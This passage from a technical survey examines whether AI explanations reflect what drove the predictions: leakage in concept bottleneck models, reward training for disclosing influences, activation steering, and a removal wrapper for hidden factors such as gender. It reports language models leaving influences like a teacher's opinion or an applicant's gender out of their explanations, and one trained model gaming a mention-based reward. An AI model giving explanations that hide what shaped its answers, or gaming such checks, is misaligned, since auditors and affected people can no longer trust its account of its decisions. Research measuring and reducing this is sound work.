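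Both labels are right, and both equations are easy to read. The equations show how the concepts combine, which a list doesn't. But the two reviews have identical concept values, so the labels differ only because the weights, which are computed from the text, differ. The explanation shows that side effects counted for little in the first review, but not why. The reason could be the remark that most other medications cause them too, or the reviewer's cheerful tone.

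If someone corrects "effective" to 0 in the first review and the weights stay the same, the total falls to −0.3 and the label becomes negative. Correcting "side effects" to 0 only raises the probability of a positive label from 0.85 to 0.88.

The weights can carry much of the information that determines the predicted label. De Santis and colleagues used Self-LICEM, the version in which a language model supplies the concept values by answering yes or no, to classify bank customers' questions into 77 types using four concepts, such as "mentions a transaction". Four yes-or-no answers have only 16 combinations, so if the types are equally common, no fixed rule that uses only those answers can be right more than $16/77\approx21\%$ of the time. A decision tree, which is such a rule, was right 8.3% of the time, while Self-LICEM was right 89.3% of the time.

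Most of that accuracy must therefore come from the weights and biases. Nothing in training prevents this. In Self-LICEM, the training objective for the embeddings and weights rewards correct labels and slightly penalizes large weights and biases, but no term ties an embedding to the concept it is named after. The concept answers turn the weights on or off, and the weights can encode almost any information about the text.

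The gap is smaller where the concepts cover the task well. The table gives label accuracy in percent. The last column is for a black-box network that predicts the label directly from the text representation, and the other accuracies use the language model's own concept answers.

| Dataset | Decision tree on the concepts | Self-LICEM | Black-box network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews, four concepts | 84.0 | 89.6 | 88.8 |
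| Drug reviews, two concepts | 53.3 | 65.9 | 63.7 |
| Bank questions, four concepts | 8.3 | 89.3 | 91.8 |

With human-annotated concepts, LICEM reached 66.8% on drug reviews, against 34.6% for a bottleneck with an ordinary linear layer. The paper describes the labels as binary, and if they are, 34.6% is worse than guessing. De Santis and colleagues themselves suspect that this baseline learned the task poorly, so the comparison exaggerates how much a strict bottleneck reduces performance.

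They also replaced predicted concepts with their true values at random, with increasing probability, and measured the area under the curve of gained accuracy. On drug reviews, with human concept labels used in training, LICEM scored 3.1, the concept embedding model 2.5 and the linear bottleneck 1.1. On Italian comments, the embedding model scored 10.1 and LICEM 5.4, even though people can't read how the embedding model gets from concepts to label. A large gain from corrections shows that the concept values matter, but other information may matter a lot too, and a system with more mistakes to correct has more to gain.

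The same applies to the causal concept effect, which measures how much the predictions change when the researcher sets a concept to a different value. LICEM's effects were on average at least as large as the embedding model's and consistently larger than the linear bottleneck's. In the restaurant reviews, food and service had the largest effects. De Santis and colleagues conclude that LICEM relies more on concept values than on the embeddings and should leak less. But the effect measures only one of the two routes. A label can respond strongly to an edited concept even when much of its accuracy comes from the weights, as the bank questions suggest.

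### What a concept score can carry

Even without input-dependent weights, a bottleneck guarantees only that the label depends on the scores, and the scores may not measure the concepts they are named after. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give the example of a tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks under a microscope) and its stage (how far it has spread). Because the two are correlated, a model's score for grade may also contain information about stage, although doctors need to assess them separately.

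Leakage can coexist with perfect concept accuracy. Suppose that half of all reviewed drugs worked, and that 80% of the reviews of effective drugs and 20% of the others are positive. A model gives these scores for "effective":

| | Positive review | Negative review |
|---|---|---|
| The drug worked | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| The drug did not work | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Every concept is correct when scores above 0.5 count as "yes". But the exact score also encodes the label, which a flexible final step can recover.

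Parisini and colleagues measure this with mutual information, $I$, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Uncertainty itself is the entropy $H$. Their concepts-task leakage score compares the learned score $\hat c_i$ with the true concept $c_i$:

$$CTL_i=\max\left(0,\frac{I(\hat c_i,y)-I(c_i,y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

In the example, the label has an entropy of 1 bit. The true concept provides 0.28 bits of information about the label and the learned score provides the full bit, so the leakage is 0.72 bits. A second measure, interconcept leakage, applies the same comparison to pairs of concepts. It would detect a grade score that contains more information about stage than the true grade does.

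A model can have severe leakage even when its accuracy is high. On 3dshapes, a set of computer-generated images, Parisini and colleagues trained two bottleneck models that both predicted concepts and labels with 100% accuracy. The models differed only in how strongly training rewarded correct concepts. When the researchers replaced all the concept scores with the true values, one model's label accuracy stayed at 100%, but the other's fell to about 33% because its final step had learned to use information other than the concepts.

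The correlation between the leakage score and this kind of loss ranged from 0.54 to 0.84 across six versions of three artificial datasets. This is reassuring but not independent proof, because Parisini and colleagues consider the loss a coarse measure. A large loss always indicates leakage, but a small one doesn't rule it out. Both leakage scores also require true concept labels, which most users of language models don't have.

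They found that leakage increased in eight of nine comparisons when the concepts were insufficient for the task, and in seven of nine when the final step was too simple to combine them correctly. The drug reviews have both problems, since two concepts can't express that a side effect is excusable, and a fixed linear layer couldn't use that information if they did. Representing a concept by many numbers makes leakage worse, because the extra numbers can encode anything that helps predict the label. Parisini and colleagues argue that this makes concept embedding models uninterpretable whatever their settings. LICEM's weights come from embeddings of the same type, so the argument applies to them too.

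*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces the problem to the training objective, which rewards each component of the representation for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for encoding anything else. In the worst case, a component could encode the whole input and still satisfy the objective.

They tested for leakage by leaving some properties of an image out of the concepts and checking whether the representation still revealed them. On Shapes3D, another set of artificial images, the task was to name an object's shape. The bottleneck model's representation removed 18% of the uncertainty about the colours of the floor and walls, beyond what the true concepts already revealed, compared with 46% for an ordinary network. It also removed 21% of the uncertainty about orientation, which was irrelevant to the task,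 compared with 41% for a concept embedding model and 43% for the ordinary network. So some leakage is information that training gave the model no reason to discard, rather than a shortcut to the label.

The same paper tests whether each component represents only its own concept. Representations in bottleneck models generally matched the concept labels better than those in ordinary networks, but didn't consistently keep the concepts separate. One of the measures, the oracle impurity score, checks whether a component predicts other concepts better than the true concept would. Almudévar and colleagues recommend it as a practical substitute when the information that might leak is unlabeled. Parisini and colleagues found that it stays well above zero even for models built so that they cannot leak, and that it varies greatly when repeated on the same model. It may still be useful for ranking very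 different models, but a single value isn't very informative.

### Re-supplying a value the model already gave

Leakage complicates the control that gives the model the value it already chose. Supplying that value again leaves a written list unchanged, but it usually changes the score in a bottleneck model with numerical scores.

Re-supplying a concept the model has already stated may change the label, because the user supplies "yes" and the model needs a number. Almudévar and colleagues explain that the usual method uses the 95th percentile of that concept's scores for "yes" and the 5th percentile for "no". If the model's own score for "effective" was 1.2 and the 95th percentile is 4.0, re-supplying "yes" raises the score to 4.0. The stated concept is the same, but the information in the exact score is lost.

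He and colleagues' blood-cell results show the likely effect on accuracy. Their ordinary bottleneck predicted 95.6% of the 31 concepts correctly, or about 1.4 mistakes per image. Correcting all the concepts therefore changed one or two values per image and supplied again about thirty that were already right. Diagnostic accuracy fell from 98.8% to 98.0%. If the label depended only on what the concepts mean, supplying the true concepts should not have made the diagnoses worse.

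The fall is modest, and a correction experiment mixes the two kinds of replacement. A cleaner experiment would re-supply only the model's own predictions, including the mistakes. Any fall in accuracy would then have to come from losing the exact scores, and researchers could subtract it from the effect of real corrections.

Some of the extra information in numerical scores may be legitimate. A score of 0.7 instead of 0.9 may mean that the patient was vague about whether the drug worked, and a sensible label should reflect that. The hard bottleneck's lower accuracy on blood cells before correction, 95.9% against 98.8%, is consistent with this, because rounding removes real uncertainty along with leakage. But a reader who sees only "effective: yes" gets neither the uncertainty nor the leaked information, so a label computed from the score still depends on something the explanation leaves out.

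### Designs that reduce leakage, and their cost

The oldest remedy for leakage is to round the concept scores, which makes the bottleneck "hard". In He and colleagues' comparison, a hard bottleneck was 4.4 points less accurate than an ordinary one on birds and 2.2 points less accurate on animals. Parisini and colleagues treat a hard bottleneck as free of leakage by definition, provided that its concept predictor is trained without the labels.

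Language models often fail to meet that condition. A written "yes" or "no" can't encode the label in decimal places, but if the model has read the question about the label, its likely answer to that question can affect the concepts. A model inclined to answer "positive" may write "side effects: no" about a patient who mentioned mild drowsiness. Two such lines are more than enough to pass a binary label to a second call that doesn't include the review. Asking for the concepts in a prompt that doesn't mention the label reduces this risk, and comparing the concepts with human annotations can reveal the label's influence.

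Almudévar and colleagues keep numerical scores but add a penalty for encoding anything beyond the concept. In the simplest case it is proportional to

$$\sum_j\big(z_j-g(c_j)\big)^2,$$

where $z_j$ is the score and $g(c_j)$ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. All effective drugs are then pulled towards the same score, so differences between them can no longer signal the label. They call the result a minimal concept bottleneck model. The table shows how much uncertainty about the left-out, task-relevant properties the representation removed ("leaked") and how accurate the labels were, both in percent. MPI3D is another artificial set in which the task is to name an object's shape.

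| Penalty | MPI3D: leaked | MPI3D: accuracy | Birds: leaked | Birds: accuracy | Animals: leaked | Animals: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 | 99.9 | 3.8 | 77.6 | 1.4 | 91.1 |
| Low | 10.7 | 92.7 | 3.4 | 78.3 | 1.0 | 90.6 |
| Medium | 6.7 | 46.0 | 2.8 | 77.4 | 0.9 | 90.1 |
| High | 0.0 | 24.9 | 2.4 | 73.5 | 0.7 | 88.7 |

On MPI3D, an ordinary bottleneck seems to identify almost every shape from the concepts, but accuracy falls to 25% once the leak is closed, because the concepts contain very little information about shape. On birds and animals, where the concepts are informative, the highest penalty reduced accuracy by 4.1 and 2.4 points. Lower penalties reduced it by a point or less and brought larger gains from corrections, except on animals, where corrections helped all the methods about equally. The penalty hardly helped on CIFAR-10, a set of everyday photographs,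 where the highest setting reduced leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6% and lowered accuracy by 3.3 points.

A low leakage figure doesn't guarantee that the bottleneck is free of leakage either. On Shapes3D, the lowest penalty reduced the figure to 2.5%, but the model still named every shape correctly, while two models that round their concepts named only 30% correctly. The measure tracks the colours of the floor and walls, so information about the shape could still pass through the scores unmeasured.

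When the concepts can't cover the task, another option is to pass the remaining information through a separate channel. Sun and colleagues do this in a version of their system that writes text, because no list of concepts is enough to choose every next word. They place a layer of unnamed neurons beside the concept neurons. The final layer could then rely on the unnamed neurons alone. To prevent this, they train a classifier to detect the concepts in the unnamed layer, and train that layer so that the classifier does no better than chance.

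They then set one concept neuron to a very high value and checked whether the model wrote about that concept. For encyclopedia topics, it did in 76% of cases with the extra training and 21% without it. For news topics, the figures were 85% and 52%. Most of the text was less fluent than an ordinary model's, as measured by another language model's perplexity, which rose from 12.5 to 18.3 on news.

Almudévar and colleagues suggest a similar design for classification as future work, with an extra component for whatever the concepts leave out. The drug review's label would then come from "effective", "side effects" and "other". If "other" contributed most of the score, a reader could at least tell that the two named concepts did not account for the label.

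## Experiments that train or constrain models to rely on what they state

A bottleneck makes the label depend on the concepts by replacing the part of the system that computes the label. Other researchers keep an ordinary language model and try to make its label and explanation agree by changing one to match the other. A better explanation helps an auditor who wants to find out whether a hiring model uses age, but an applicant who doesn't want her age to count needs a different decision.

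### Rewarding explanations that mention what mattered

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained models to mention an influence exactly when it changed the answer. They asked a model a question, inserted a word or phrase into the question, and asked again. The model then explained its new answer, and a program checked whether the explanation mentioned the insertion. If $I$ is 1 when the answer changed and $M$ is 1 when the explanation mentions the insertion, the reward is

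$$r=\mathbf{1}[M=I].$$

The model therefore earns 1 for mentioning an insertion that changed its answer, or for leaving out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise.

Some insertions were random words. For example, adding "secretly" to "Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report" changes the story. Others were opinions in favour of a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A".

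Cheah and colleagues used reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 explanations for each prompt, and training made the ones with above-average reward more likely. Half of the insertions had changed the answer, so a model that always mentioned the insertion, or never did, would receive an average reward of only 0.5.

The final score is the correlation between $I$ and $M$ over a dataset. If 100 insertions changed the answer and 100 did not, a model that mentions 83 of the influential ones and 17 of the others scores 0.66. The table gives the scores before and after training, on new questions from the training datasets and on other datasets.

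| Model and insertion | Training datasets: before | Training datasets: after | New datasets: before | New datasets: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, random words | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B, random words | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, opinions | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, opinions | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

Cheah and colleagues' conclusion that the training carries over well to new datasets holds for opinions, especially in Qwen3-8B, but not for random words, where both trained models score close to zero on those datasets.

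The evidence that training on one kind of insertion helps with the other is weaker still. In Cheah and colleagues' table of results, Llama's score on opinions rose from 0.038 to 0.057 after training only on random words. Their text gives this score as 0.178 and suggests that Llama had partly learned an abstract rule connecting influence with disclosure, but the table lists 0.178 for the reverse case, training on opinions and testing on random words. Qwen3-8B gained almost nothing in either direction on the training datasets. A model that has learned to disclose a teacher's opinion may still fail to disclose the influence of an applicant's age.

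### What the reward can teach

A model could earn much of the reward for opinions without using any information about how it reached its answer. The opinions always favour a wrong answer, so if the model usually answers correctly without them, an answer that matches the teacher's has usually been swayed by the teacher. Because the model writes its explanation after its answer, it can simply mention the teacher whenever the two answers match. This may be why both models scored higher on opinions than on random words. These disclosures would still be useful to a reader, but the rule wouldn't help with a concept such as age, which doesn't recommend an answer.

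The reward also depends only on whether a word appears in the explanation, whatever role the explanation gives it. In one question, Remy is in a hurry to give directions and cuts to the chase, and the model must choose what Remy will want to do next. The model first chose "give directions in an organized fashion". When the researchers changed "organized" to "tutorially organized", it switched to the option of making sure that the directions were accurate. After training, one model explained this choice by saying that Remy would be concise, without worrying about whether the directions were accurate or organised "in a tutorially fashion". This explanation earned the reward because it contains "tutorially", although it gives the word no role in the decision and contradicts the chosen answer.

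In another experiment in the same paper, Cheah and colleagues distinguished recognising an influence from disclosing it. They trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. When the insertion was a random word, training raised the correlation between Qwen3-8B's predictions and the actual changes from 0.24 to 0.55 on new questions. But when models trained this way explained their answers, they often wrote only that the word had not affected the decision. Liu and colleagues found a similar gap in a model they trained to state hidden rules, which it then failed to apply.

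The reward applies only to the explanation, so the method is meant to change the report and leave the decision alone. But the same weights produce both, so training on explanations could also change the answers. Cheah and colleagues did not measure how far the answers shifted or whether accuracy fell. Without these measurements, the gains are harder to interpret, because the influence labels came from the model before training. They acknowledge that a score could rise partly because the model's decisions moved towards those labels.

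The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the final scores use the trained model's decisions or the original model's. If they use the original's, they measure how well the trained model explains the original model's decisions. Either way, the evaluation and the reward both measure how closely mentions of an insertion match its influence. Cheah and colleagues looked for two ways of gaming the reward. The trained models did not copy more of the prompt into their explanations, but they wrote shorter ones, especially when they didn't mention the insertion.

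### Steering the explanation

A model's explanation can also be changed without retraining. In the newer version of *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) look for a direction in the model's activations that separates faithful from unfaithful explanations, then push the activations along it. In their example, a model answers a two-step question correctly, but its explanation names Morris Halle as the link between the steps, while the decoded activations contain Noam Chomsky. After steering, the explanation names Chomsky.

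The model answers before it explains, so this steering changes only the explanation. Bhan and colleagues say it improves faithfulness, but they judge this with NeuroFaith's own measure, which also supplied the labels they used to find the steering direction.

Chomsky was also the correct link, so the example would look the same if steering had simply made the explanation more accurate about the world. Cases where the activations contain a wrong link would show whether steering makes explanations more faithful or just more accurate, since a more faithful explanation should name the wrong link and a more accurate one should name the correct link. The directions that Bhan and colleagues found for different tasks sometimes opposed each other, so steering might need a new direction for each task.

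### Training the answer to follow the explanation

After using mediation tests to measure how much models' answers depended on their written reasoning, Paul and colleagues built a training method called FRODO in 2024 to strengthen that dependence. As Cheah and colleagues describe it, one module writes the reasoning and another gives the answer. The writing module learns from pairs of texts to prefer valid reasoning to reasoning that is deliberately wrong or irrelevant. The answering module's training objective has several parts and explicitly requires the answer to depend on the reasoning.

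FRODO therefore changes how the model decides, but it doesn't ensure that the reasoning mentions everything that shaped the decision, such as an applicant's age. Because the training contrasts good reasoning with corrupted reasoning, a test that corrupts the reasoning would partly repeat the training, so independent evidence would have to come from a different kind of test.

After such training, a model can also still draw its answer directly from the input. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, mention a more recent method by Jia and colleagues that targets this problem. It intervenes during training so that the information behind the answer passes through the written reasoning instead of coming directly from the prompt.

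*Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* trains a system to depend on named concepts, in this case facial movements. An image network estimates the strength of each movement, and a small classifier computes the emotion label from those strengths. A language model only words the explanation and doesn't choose the label. The researchers supply a graph that specifies which movements should matter for each emotion and in which direction.

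Let $\hat y_c$ be the score for emotion $c$, and $\hat y_c^{(k)}$ the score after setting movement $k$ to zero. Training adds one of two penalties for each movement:

$$\text{relevant: }\max\big(0,\ \gamma-s\,(\hat y_c-\hat y_c^{(k)})\big),\qquad \text{irrelevant: }\big(\hat y_c-\hat y_c^{(k)}\big)^2.$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the movement supports the emotion and −1 if it counts against it. Removing a relevant movement must shift the score in the right direction by at least $\gamma$, and removing an irrelevant one must leave the score unchanged.

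The researchers tested this on images of people in pain, where a standard formula specifies the six relevant movements. Agreement between those six and the movements the model relied on rose from 0.08 to 0.57. The model became slightly worse at detecting pain. The probability that it ranked a random image with pain above a random one without it fell from 0.83 to 0.79.

The method changes the model's decision, and the evaluation uses the same interventions and list of relevant movements as the training, though on people the model had not seen. The paper describes this as a test of whether the model follows a given structure. The training makes the label depend on whatever concepts the designer lists, including wrong ones. In a control experiment on emotions, the researchers scrambled the graph before training, and the model's agreement was 0.71 with the scrambled graph and 0.44 with the original.

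It also didn't make the written explanation follow the classifier. When the language model named movements freely, deleting a relevant movement from the internal scores removed it from the text only 6% of the time. The researchers then made the model very unlikely to name any movement with a low score, which raised the rate to 62%. The paper calls the result faithful by construction. That seems too strong, although the measure also counts a failure whenever the text hadn't named the movement before the deletion.

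An ordinary language model without such training did reasonably well on a related test when it received the list of movements in words. Its prediction changed as the graph required after 57% of the relevant deletions and stayed consistent after 72% of the irrelevant ones. So a model that has only the concepts to work from can show much of the desired behaviour without being trained for it.

### Deleting what the explanation leaves out

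Luo and colleagues also start from the idea that a model can't use what it doesn't receive. Their method, the removal wrapper, deletes from the input every concept that the explanation doesn't credit, then queries the model again with the same question. It needs no access to the model's weights.

They call an explanation complete if every concept it doesn't credit has no effect on the answer, and sound if every concept it credits does have an effect. The explanations in the nursing example from *Walk the Talk?* are incomplete because they leave out gender. An explanation that cited age when age made no difference would be unsound. The removal wrapper is intended only to make explanations complete.

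For the nursing question, it works as follows.

1. An auxiliary language model lists the concepts in the question: the applicants' ages, their genders, and their traits and skills.
2. The main model chooses the 26-year-old woman, say, and credits her age and her skill at solving problems.
3. The auxiliary model finds that the explanation doesn't credit gender and rewrites the question without it. Candidate A is now a 54-year-old who is highly intelligent and compassionate, and candidate B is a 26-year-old who enjoys helping people and solves problems well. The words "he" and "she" have to go too.
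4. The main model answers the rewritten question in a new context, where it can't see the original question or its earlier response. The user receives this second answer and its explanation.

The method changes the decision instead of revealing what influenced it. Luo and colleagues justify this by observing that hidden influences often should not count. That is reasonable for gender in hiring, but not for every task. In the medical question from *Walk the Talk?*, the explanations never cited the patient's mental status, so the wrapper would delete it and ask again for the best treatment, even though a doctor would probably want the model to consider it.

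The four steps need about five model calls, compared with one for an ordinary answer. Two go to the main model and three to the auxiliary model, which lists the concepts, checks the explanation and rewrites the question. Luo and colleagues do not report how much time or money the steps take, or how they affect accuracy.

### What the guarantee requires

Luo and colleagues say that the wrapper guarantees completeness for the concepts it has identified, assuming that the auxiliary model works correctly and that the explanations of the first and second answers credit the same concepts.

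Explanations need to be consistent, because if a second explanation cites only skills while age still affects the answer, age becomes a hidden influence. In the original nursing trials, GPT-3.5 cited age 62% of the time, so two independent explanations would differ on whether they cite age with probability $2\times0.62\times0.38\approx0.47$. The models Luo and colleagues tested were much more consistent. On questions from BBQ, the average disagreement per concept was 11.4% for Qwen3.5-9B, 7.7% for Qwen3.5-27B and 6.2% for Gemma-4-12B.

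Even when both assumptions hold, a deleted concept can influence the final answer by affecting which other concepts are kept. Suppose a model favours women and cites whatever helps its preferred candidate. When the woman is older, the model cites age, and the wrapper deletes everything else. When she is younger but more skilled, it cites skills, and the wrapper deletes age. The second answer favours the woman both times, although the rewritten question never mentions gender and the explanation cites everything left in it. Detecting this influence requires swapping the genders in the original question and rerunning the whole procedure.

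### How well removal works

Luo and colleagues tested the wrapper on multiple-choice questions with a planted hint and on 100 questions from BBQ. The table gives the correlation between how much each concept affects the answers and how often explanations credit it, the measure that *Walk the Talk?* introduced. The instruction was to ignore the user's opinion in the hint experiment, and to cite exactly the factors that influenced the answer in the BBQ experiment. For the last column, the model also split each question into subquestions and answered them in separate contexts.

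| Questions and model | Ordinary prompt | Added instruction | Removal | Removal with subquestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hints, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.87 | not tested |
| Hints, Gemma-4-12B | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.92 | not tested |
| BBQ, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| BBQ, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| BBQ, Gemma-4-12B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The large gains on hints come from conditions that suit the method. The scores cover only questions where the hint had changed the model's answer, and each question has just two concepts, the hint and the question itself. The wrapper deletes any hint that the explanation doesn't credit, so most hints have no effect and aren't mentioned, which almost guarantees a high correlation.

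On BBQ, where the concepts are more like those in a real decision, the gains are smaller and the uncertainty intervals overlap. Removal roughly halved the number of influential concepts that explanations left out for Qwen3.5-27B (from 12 to 6) and Gemma-4-12B (from 19 to 10), but for Qwen3.5-9B it rose from 15 to 16. Luo and colleagues attribute this to that model's less consistent explanations, which led the wrapper to delete different concepts from one run to the next.

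The method involves no training, but some of the tests overlap with it. One measures how often explanations credit a hint that changed the answer. The rate rose from 23% to 100% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 12% to 100% for Gemma-4-12B. Luo and colleagues prove that it must reach 100%, because the wrapper deletes every uncredited hint. The BBQ correlations use the wrapper's auxiliary model and its steps for listing concepts, deleting them and deciding which ones an explanation credits. If that model overlooks a concept, the concept stays in the question and the test doesn't measure its effect.

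A more independent test is whether explanations help an observer predict the model's other answers, although the auxiliary model also served as the observer. On hints, the normalised gain rose from −8% to 21% for Qwen3.5-9B and from −19% to 13% for Gemma-4-12B. On BBQ, removal alone made little difference. The gain was 1%, 4% and 13% for the three models in the table's order, compared with 1%, 5% and 10% with the ordinary prompt. Adding subquestions raised the gain to 13% and 18% for the Qwen models but lowered it to 7% for Gemma.

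Subquestions may help because removal does not address unsound explanations. If a model cites age when age made no difference, age stays in the question and the model can cite it again. For Qwen3.5-27B on BBQ, combining subquestions with removal reduced the number of concepts the model credited too readily in its explanations from 25 to 12.
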